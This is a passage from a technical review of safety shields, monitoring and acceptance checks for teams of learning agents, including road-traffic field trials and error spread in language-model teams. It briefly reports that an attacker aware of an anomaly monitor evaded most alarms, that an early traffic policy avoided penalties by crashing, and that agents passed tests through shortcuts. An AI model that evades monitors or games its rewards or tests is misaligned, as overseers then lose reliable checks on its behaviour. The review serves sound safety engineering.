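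In the two-agent example, suppose the backup is to do nothing and a deviation above 2.05 counts as a collision. From (2, 1.7), the learned policies would take the deviations to (2.11, 1.96). Only agent 1 fails the check, so only it switches to the backup, and the deviations move to (1.6, 1.96). From (2, 2), both agents fail and switch, and the deviations move to (1.6, 1.6). The learned policies then pass the check again and push the deviations back up. The deviations keep moving between about 1.5 and 2.05 and never settle, although they do settle under the 5% rule. MAMPS prevents the agents from entering a forbidden set, but an engineer who also needs them to settle has to add that requirement.

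Zhang and colleagues tested teams of three and four simulated robots that had to reach their goals among three or four obstacles, with 500 episodes per setting. They trained the policies with MADDPG and penalized collisions in the reward. Without a shield, four robots among four obstacles stayed safe less than half the time. MAMPS and a simpler shield that stopped the whole team at once both kept every robot safe in every episode, but the robots reached far more goals with MAMPS, often about ten times as many.

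With three robots, MAMPS reached almost as many goals as the unshielded policy, but with four, substantially fewer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the robots braked more because they encountered each other more often. The comparison favours the unshielded policy, because a robot that reached its goal after a collision still counted as a success.

The method needs a central controller with access to every robot's state, and a deterministic model that predicts their movements correctly. The agents also need somewhere safe to stop, which a robot on a factory floor usually has but an aircraft doesn't.

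### Allowing a small probability of failure

Ruling out every possible failure may be too strict in a system with chance events, since almost any action can have some small risk. Blocking only actions whose risk exceeds a threshold is less strict, but the small risks it allows add up. An agent that takes ten actions, each with a 4% chance of failure, fails about a third of the time.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose an agent starts in room A or room B with equal probability, each room has an action that always leads to failure, and the limit on the total risk is 50%. A policy that takes the action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the agent is in one room, the shield has no information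 about what it would have done in the other. Blocking the action in either room therefore interferes with a safe policy, and allowing it in both lets the unsafe policy through.

A shield therefore needs rules, set in advance, for which risks to accept. For example, it could allow the action in room A and always block it in room B. Heck and colleagues build such shields from logs of the agent's behaviour. They check the logged choices one at a time and allow each one only if the worst policy the shield would then permit still meets the limit.

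In one test, an agent had to serve as many requests as possible before a battery ran out. Its probability of failure was 47.9% without a shield, well above the 5% limit. A shield with a separate threshold for each action blocked nothing, so it left that probability unchanged. A shield that allowed only the safest actions reduced it to zero but let through only 77.1% of the agent's choices. The shield built from logs let through 84.8% and reduced the probability of failure to exactly 5%. Even the slowest shield in the tests handled about 700 checks a second.

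### When the model is wrong

In the two-agent example, the 5% rule relies on each agent keeping 0.8 of its deviation. If the true figure is 0.9, the actions of 0.3 that the shield allows at (2, 2) take both agents to 2.1, beyond the collision limit. If the engineer knows only that the figure is between 0.75 and 0.9, the shield has to use 0.9 and cut the actions to 0.1.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to models with unknown probabilities. They sample each action many times in a simulator, calculate an interval for each probability, and build a shield for the worst values in those intervals. The shield keeps a budget for the remaining probability of failure. An agent may take a risk only if the worst-case expected budget it needs afterwards is no larger than what it has left.

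If an action leads to no crash in 20 samples, the best estimate of its crash probability is zero, but a 95% confidence interval extends to 17%. If the model has 1,000 such probabilities and all the intervals must be correct at once with 95% confidence, the upper limit rises to 41%. With 2,000 crash-free samples per action, this limit falls to about 0.5%.

The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. With few samples, shields built from the best estimates often missed the required safety level. The robust shields met it but gave lower rewards, which approached those of a shield with the true model as the number of samples grew. In some tasks with very few samples, the intervals were so wide that no robust shield existed. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured safety on only 15 episodes at a time, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements.

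Both studies have a single agent. For a team, the engineer has to sample joint actions. Taking 1,000 samples of each of the 625 joint actions in the earlier four-agent example would require 625,000 samples for every joint state.

### When no admissible action exists

A badly designed barrier function can require actions that the agents cannot perform. Suppose a robot may approach a wall at up to 1 m/s for each metre of distance. At 2 metres it may be moving at 2 m/s, and it must then decelerate at 2 m/s² to stay within the limit. If its brakes can manage only half that, no admissible action exists. With a limit of 0.5 m/s per metre, a robot moving at 2 m/s starts braking 4 metres from the wall, and the brakes are strong enough for any speed up to 2 m/s.

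It is best to find such states before release. The contract method finds them when it discards states without suitable lists of actions, and it rejects the contract if the starting state is among them. The kind of backward calculation used to compute backprojection sets can also find states from which no action avoids failure. Better sensors help when the problem is missing information. In Yang and Yoshida's grid tests, extending the view of three agents from one cell to two almost eliminated the problem.

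The shield still needs a fallback in case every available action exceeds the risk threshold after release. TempestPy then allows the actions with the lowest risk, which is sensible, but the original guarantee no longer applies. The engineer should log every such event, because it means the agents have left the region the shield was designed for.

### Deadlock

Shielded agents can get stuck on one another as well as on obstacles. The two robots in the corridor never collide, but after ten seconds they are little more than a centimetre from the minimum distance and have almost stopped. Neither can pass, and nothing in the filter makes one of them back up.

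One remedy is to treat deadlock as a safety violation. Adalat and colleagues did this for two trains that meet on a single track, and they allowed the contracts to include promises to yield. The search accepted 337 of 4,097 candidates. A shield built this way has to keep a train from entering a stretch of track if the two trains would then block each other.

The logic used for these rules can forbid an event but can't require that one eventually happen. A train that waits in a siding forever breaks no rule as long as the model doesn't count it as deadlocked, so testers must measure how often the agents finish the task with the shield in place, as well as how often they collide. If the agents finish too rarely, the engineer can give one agent priority or use constrained training to teach them to plan around each other.

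### Agents outside the shield

A shield for a team often relies on every member obeying it. MAMPS assumes that all agents will brake when necessary, and a contract assumes that they all choose from their lists. Neither assumption holds when the agents include a car from another company.

In the two-agent example, suppose only agent 1 follows the local rule. From (2, 2), its deviation shrinks by 5% a step, which is enough to keep the pair from diverging. But this doesn't prevent a collision, because agent 2 moves to 2.2 at the first step, past the collision limit. Agent 2's deviation peaks at 2.44 before it also falls.

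The safest approach is to treat unshielded agents as opponents. TempestPy can model the system as a game in which these agents always make the worst possible move. The resulting guarantee holds whatever they do, provided that the model includes all their possible actions. This approach can also make the shielded agents much more cautious than they need to be, since most unshielded agents aren't trying to cause an accident.

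*A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar assumption in a barrier function for aircraft. The function depends on the shortest time in which another aircraft could reach this one if it gave chase within its speed and acceleration limits, rather than on the distance between them. Two aircraft that are close together but flying apart may then count as low risk, because the pursuer would first have to turn around.

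In long simulations, aircraft with this barrier made up to twice as much progress along their routes as aircraft with a distance-based one and had half the collision rate, though some collisions still occurred. The calculation assumes the worst about the pursuer's intentions, but it also assumes that the other aircraft keeps flying straight, so it doesn't predict how a chase would end. It also depends on the limits that the engineer enters for the pursuer. If a real pursuer can fly faster or turn more sharply than those limits allow, the shield may not leave the other aircraft enough time to get away.

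## Judging whether the map is good enough to deploy

A reviewer approving a release needs to check whether the map covers the agents that will be deployed, in the conditions they will meet, but doesn't need to repeat the tests.

### Questions for the developer

The reviewer should first find out what counts as a failure. An adequate definition gives an event, a threshold and a time limit, such as a gap below 5 metres within ten minutes. A definition based only on stability is weak, because a platoon can be string stable and still collide. One based on average reward is also weak, because the average can hide rare crashes.

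The developer should also state the operating range, with limits for every variable that affects the outcome, including relative speeds, and compare those limits with recordings from the place where the agents will work. Repeating the simulator's default starting states is a weak answer because they may leave out situations that the agents later get themselves into.

Every map inherits the errors of its simulator. An adequate evaluation compares the simulator's predicted next states with the actual ones in real recordings, and shows that the margin in the certificate or shield is larger than the difference. Simulated traffic that looks real isn't enough, since it may still react wrongly to the agents' actions.

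The reviewer needs test results at the largest planned team size, or a proof whose conditions hold at that size. A claim that "the method scales" often means only that the computation finishes or that the average reward holds up.

The answer about partners should list the version of every policy in the team and describe any people or outside systems nearby. A developer who has tested only copies of one policy hasn't tested the mixed team that will exist partway through an update.

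The reviewer also has to know what supports each part of the map, which may be a proof, a statistical limit on the failure rate, or only a search that found no failures. A statistical claim should state the limit, the confidence level and the distribution of starting states. "We ran 10,000 simulations without a failure" is weak evidence unless the developer fixed the region beforehand and drew the starting states from it at random.

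The agents will eventually leave the mapped range, so the developer should explain how the system detects this, what it does next, and from which states that response still works. A plan for a human to take over is weak unless someone has measured how long the takeover takes.

A strong answer to one question can't make up for a weak answer to another. For example, a proof that assumes perfect sensors is of little use if nobody knows the real sensor delay.

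### An invented acceptance record

The following record is invented. It describes a platoon of ten vehicles.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | A person drives the first vehicle, and nine followers run policy version 3.2. Each follower reacts only to the vehicle ahead and aims for a gap of 20 m. |
| Failure | A gap below 5 m, or a gap error that grows from one vehicle to the next, within 10 minutes |
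| Certified range | Speeds of 20–25 m/s, gap errors up to 3 m, leader braking at up to 1 m/s², sensor delay up to 0.1 s. A verifier proved the small-gain condition for every follower, with a margin for model error. |
| Tested range | Speeds of 10–30 m/s, gap errors up to 8 m, leader braking at up to 4 m/s², sensor delay up to 0.2 s. There was no failure in 2,995 random starts with the shield on, which gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of starts fail. |
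| Untested range | Rain and ice, speeds below 10 m/s, harder braking by the leader, other cars cutting in |
| Shield | Brakes a follower before it gets too close to stop behind the vehicle ahead. Assumes that every vehicle can brake at 6 m/s². |
| Outside the tested range | A conventional controller widens the gaps to 40 m, and the drivers take over. |
| Changes that void the approval | An extra vehicle, a new policy version in any vehicle, different sensors or brakes, a measured delay above 0.2 s, or a model error above the margin |

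A reviewer would have good reason to reject this application. The operator can keep the platoon off the road when it rains, but can't stop the leader from braking hard or other cars from cutting in. The policy therefore needs to be tested for both hard braking and cut-ins before release.

The statistical limit is also too loose. If the platoon sets off 20 times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means about seven failures a year. The developer would need about 22,000 runs without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that there will be no more than one a year on average.

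If an eleventh vehicle that meets the same condition joined at the back, the proof would still hold, but the developer would have to repeat the random runs because they used ten vehicles.

### How an approved map goes out of date

A map can become wrong after release even if nobody changes the policies, and a common cause is sensor delay. Suppose an agent subtracts 1.2 times its measured deviation at every step. With up-to-date measurements, a deviation of 1 becomes −0.2 and soon vanishes. If the measurements are one step old, the agent keeps correcting errors it has already corrected, and the deviation swings back and forth, with the swings growing by about 10% a step.

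The environment can also drift. Suppose wear causes each agent in the two-agent example to keep 0.91 of its own deviation at each step, up from 0.8. Each agent alone still settles, but equal deviations inside the formerly stable square now grow by 1% a step. From (0.5, 0.5), the pair takes 70 steps to leave the square and only four more to cross the collision limit. The pair would pass a 20-step test, since both deviations would have reached only 0.61 by the end.

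Other changes come from the team itself, such as extra agents, another company's agents or an update to one member. The record therefore has to cover the whole team, and each developer has to know when the others release an update.

### Monitoring the agents after release

The simplest monitor checks the conditions in the record, such as whether every variable is in range, how many agents are present, which versions they run and how old their measurements are.

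The alarm has to leave enough time for the fallback to work. In the two-agent example, the run from (1.9, 0) exceeds a deviation of 2 at step 8 and the collision limit of 2.05 at step 9, so an alarm set at 2 leaves the fallback only one step to work. An alarm that sounds whenever the pair is outside the certified regions would sound at the start of this run, but it would also sound at (1.3, 0), from which the pair settles without help.

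A range check can't detect an agent that behaves strangely in an ordinary state. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have the agents monitor one another. Once the team's policies are fixed, each agent gets a set of neural networks that predict its teammates' next actions from its own observations. It scores each action that a teammate takes:

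score = ln(predicted probability of this action / predicted probability of the likeliest action)

Suppose the prediction is 60% for holding speed, 30% for braking and 10% for accelerating. Holding speed scores 0, braking −0.69 and accelerating −1.79. The monitor averages the scores over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold.

Kazari and colleagues tested this on teams of three to ten agents, in which an attacker either chose one agent's actions or falsified its observations. They measured accuracy as the chance that the monitor rates an attacked episode as more abnormal than a normal one. Accuracy was at least 96% in two StarCraft battles and a predator–prey game, and 87% to 98% in a food-gathering game. In the larger battle, which could last 150 steps, the monitor detected both attacks in under ten steps on average with almost no false alarms.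 A short window slowed detection because its average is noisier, so the threshold has to be more lenient to avoid false alarms.

An attacker who knew about the monitor could do full damage in the food-gathering game while triggering an alarm in only about 20% of episodes. Kazari and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The agents' observations may have too little in common for them to predict one another, or the task may need such exact coordination that a small deviation ruins it. The method also needs a network for every ordered pair of agents, so a team of ten needs 90. The tests did not include ordinary faults or small policy updates.

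This monitor detects only agents that depart from their usual behaviour, so it would miss the divergence from (2, 2) in the two-agent example, where both agents act as trained. The system also needs the range check.

### The trial with 100 cars

Field evidence on learned controllers that interact is scarce. Two cases come from Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. In November 2022, 100 cars with learned controllers meant to smooth out stop-and-go waves drove there in morning traffic. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the preparation and the results.

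The policy was trained in a simulator with one controlled car. The vehicle ahead of it replayed speeds recorded on the road, and a line of simulated human drivers followed behind. An early version learned to avoid penalties by crashing. Later candidates were compared in three kinds of traffic. One candidate improved fuel economy by 23% in a stop-and-go wave but cut the average speed by 28% on an open road, so it was used only below 60 mph, and a second policy was used above that.

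The final policy could change only the speed and gap settings of the car's own cruise control, which kept the factory safety functions in place. The team also checked that the network gave the same outputs in the car's software as in the original, and found numerous bugs in test drives. Even so, the log of the trial week lists several faults:

| Day | Cars with the learned controller | Faults |
|---|---|---|
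| Monday | 5 | Cruise control responded late; target speeds from the central server were missing or stuck at default values; the check for westbound travel was unreliable |
| Tuesday | 8 | None listed |
| Wednesday | More than 80 | Some eastbound locations counted as westbound; server offline for about 10 minutes |
| Thursday | More than 80 | Server slow or silent because its calculations had grown too large |
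| Friday | 100 | None listed |

Most of these faults were in the software and connections around the neural network, so an acceptance record that covers only the policies would miss them. The server is especially important because all the cars depended on it and could lose their target speeds at once, even though they didn't communicate with one another.

Cameras along 4.2 miles of the road recorded the surrounding traffic. Traffic differed too much between days to compare days with and without the controlled cars, so Jang and colleagues grouped vehicles by their distance behind the nearest controlled car. Those close behind varied less in speed and used less fuel. They also drove more slowly on average, which may explain part of the fuel saving. Jang and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary.

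The trial provides little evidence about how learned controllers react to one another. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023), which describes another controller from the same trial, gives the expected share of automated cars as 1–3%, or one for every 30 to 100 human-driven vehicles.

### Speed-limit signs that react to one another

In the second case, the agents interact much more closely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a … Variable Speed Limit Control System*, describe 67 electronic speed-limit controllers along 17 miles of the same road. All have run the same learned policy since March 2024. Every 30 seconds, each controller sets a limit between 30 and 70 mph, based on nearby traffic and the limit set by the next controller down the road.

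The developers trained eight controllers in simulation, then tested 34 on a simulated copy of the westbound road with several bottlenecks and different shares of drivers who obeyed the signs. They then fed the policy live sensor data without letting it change the real signs. New software versions run this way for about a month and then must pass a checklist of expected responses. This test can reveal bad choices in real traffic, including those that pass from one controller to the next, but not a feedback loop through the traffic, because drivers never see the proposed limits.

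Fixed rules correct the policy's choice if, for example, it is too far from the actual traffic speed or above the legal maximum. The table shows the percentage of the 34 million decisions made over six months that needed no correction.

| Controllers and time | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| All controllers, all day | 81.3 | 87.4 |
| Only those with the standard 70 mph maximum, all day | 98.4 | 97.6 |
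| Only those with the standard 70 mph maximum, rush hour | 93.0 | 86.5 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 98%" excludes controllers on stretches with a lower maximum, which the training didn't account for because it treated all controllers as identical. Even with those controllers excluded, the rules corrected about one in seven eastbound decisions in rush hour, when good control matters most. The percentages also measure only whether decisions followed the rules, not whether they were good.

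*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the system, compared what the agents observed in ten simulated runs and on ten real days. The real days differed from one another, and even more from the simulation. The sensors also delivered data every 30 seconds, but training had assumed once a minute. Because the rules seldom corrected the policy, the paper concludes that the policy is robust to the mismatch. For the reason just given, rare corrections are weak evidence of robustness.

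On the road, the signs correctly warned drivers of slow traffic ahead 88.6% of the time, a 14% improvement on the previous rule-based system. They responded to unexpected congestion in less than a minute on average, with 75% less delay than before. Zhang and colleagues also report that the crash rate fell by 26% and the rate of secondary crashes by 50% in a year-to-year comparison, though other changes between the years may have contributed. That comparison is with periods that had no variable limits, so it doesn't show that the learned policy is safer than the rule-based one. None of these figures measures whether a change in the limit grows as it passes from one controller to the next, which a reviewer would need to know to assess string stability.

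### Teams of language models

Language-model agents exchange text, so their joint states have no natural distance between them, and boxes and level sets don't apply directly. Researchers instead introduce an error and measure how far it spreads.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this like the network epidemic described earlier. Let β be the probability that an agent adopts an error from a teammate's message in one round, δ the rate at which agents drop it again, and ρ the spectral radius of the network of who reads whom. A small error spreads at first if

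β × ρ > δ

The estimates for a decentralized team were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. Any loop of agents that read one another has a spectral radius of at least 1, so at these values errors should spread easily in such a team. In the experiment, the error eventually reached 98% of the agents on average. The condition can be falsely reassuring for a one-way chain, because the chain's spectral radius is zero but an error can still pass from the first agent to the last. In the layered team, the error reached 92% of the agents.

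Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, estimate separately how strongly each agent passes errors on. They run the same task with and without an error and use another language model to score how much each agent's input and output change. They then combine the estimates along the team's message paths. If one agent passes on 90% of an error and the next passes on half of what it receives, 45% of the original error gets through.

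In tests with three base models and six team structures, the method's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a statistical model that predicted the final effect directly. The method can therefore help a reviewer compare designs, but its scores aren't failure probabilities and can't serve as a limit in an acceptance record.

These measurements depend on the model that does the scoring. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that mistook agents' reports of their teammates' errors for new errors. A team that caught its mistakes could then look worse than one that ignored them.

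Adding agents doesn't necessarily help either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that repeated answers from one model share an error on each question. Averaging can't remove this shared error, so the error of a team's average answer doesn't fall with the square root of the number of agents, as it would if errors were independent. Mixing models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% relative to single-model teams, but the mixed teams did no better than the best single-model team.

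A reviewer also needs to know whether a reported failure is a one-off. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, test this for single agents:

1. Build a test with a known solution, and check that the solution passes and that doing nothing fails. A second model looks for faults such as missing instructions or shortcuts.
2. Run the agent. If it fails, have a language model propose the mistake and the condition that triggered it.
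3. Build "sibling" tasks that keep this condition but change details such as the subject or file format, and see whether the same mistake recurs.
4. Group failures with the same cause and describe what they have in common.

For example, an agent may finish an analysis but never save the report. A sibling task could use a database instead of a spreadsheet and still require a saved file.

Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and agent software, and produced 536 descriptions of shared or individual failure patterns. They tested 119 proposed explanations on sibling tasks. For 48 explanations, the mistake recurred in none of the siblings. For 26, it recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds, and for only 20 did it recur in at least two-thirds. The other 25 had too few siblings for a verdict. A plausible explanation of one failure is therefore a poor basis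 for a repair until someone has retested it.

The tests also needed checking. In 1,451 attempts to build one, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates and the second model rejected another 638, often because an agent could pass by taking a shortcut. All of these failures came from agents working alone. Testing a team this way would require siblings that change the partners as well as the task, since a mistake may occur only with certain teammates.
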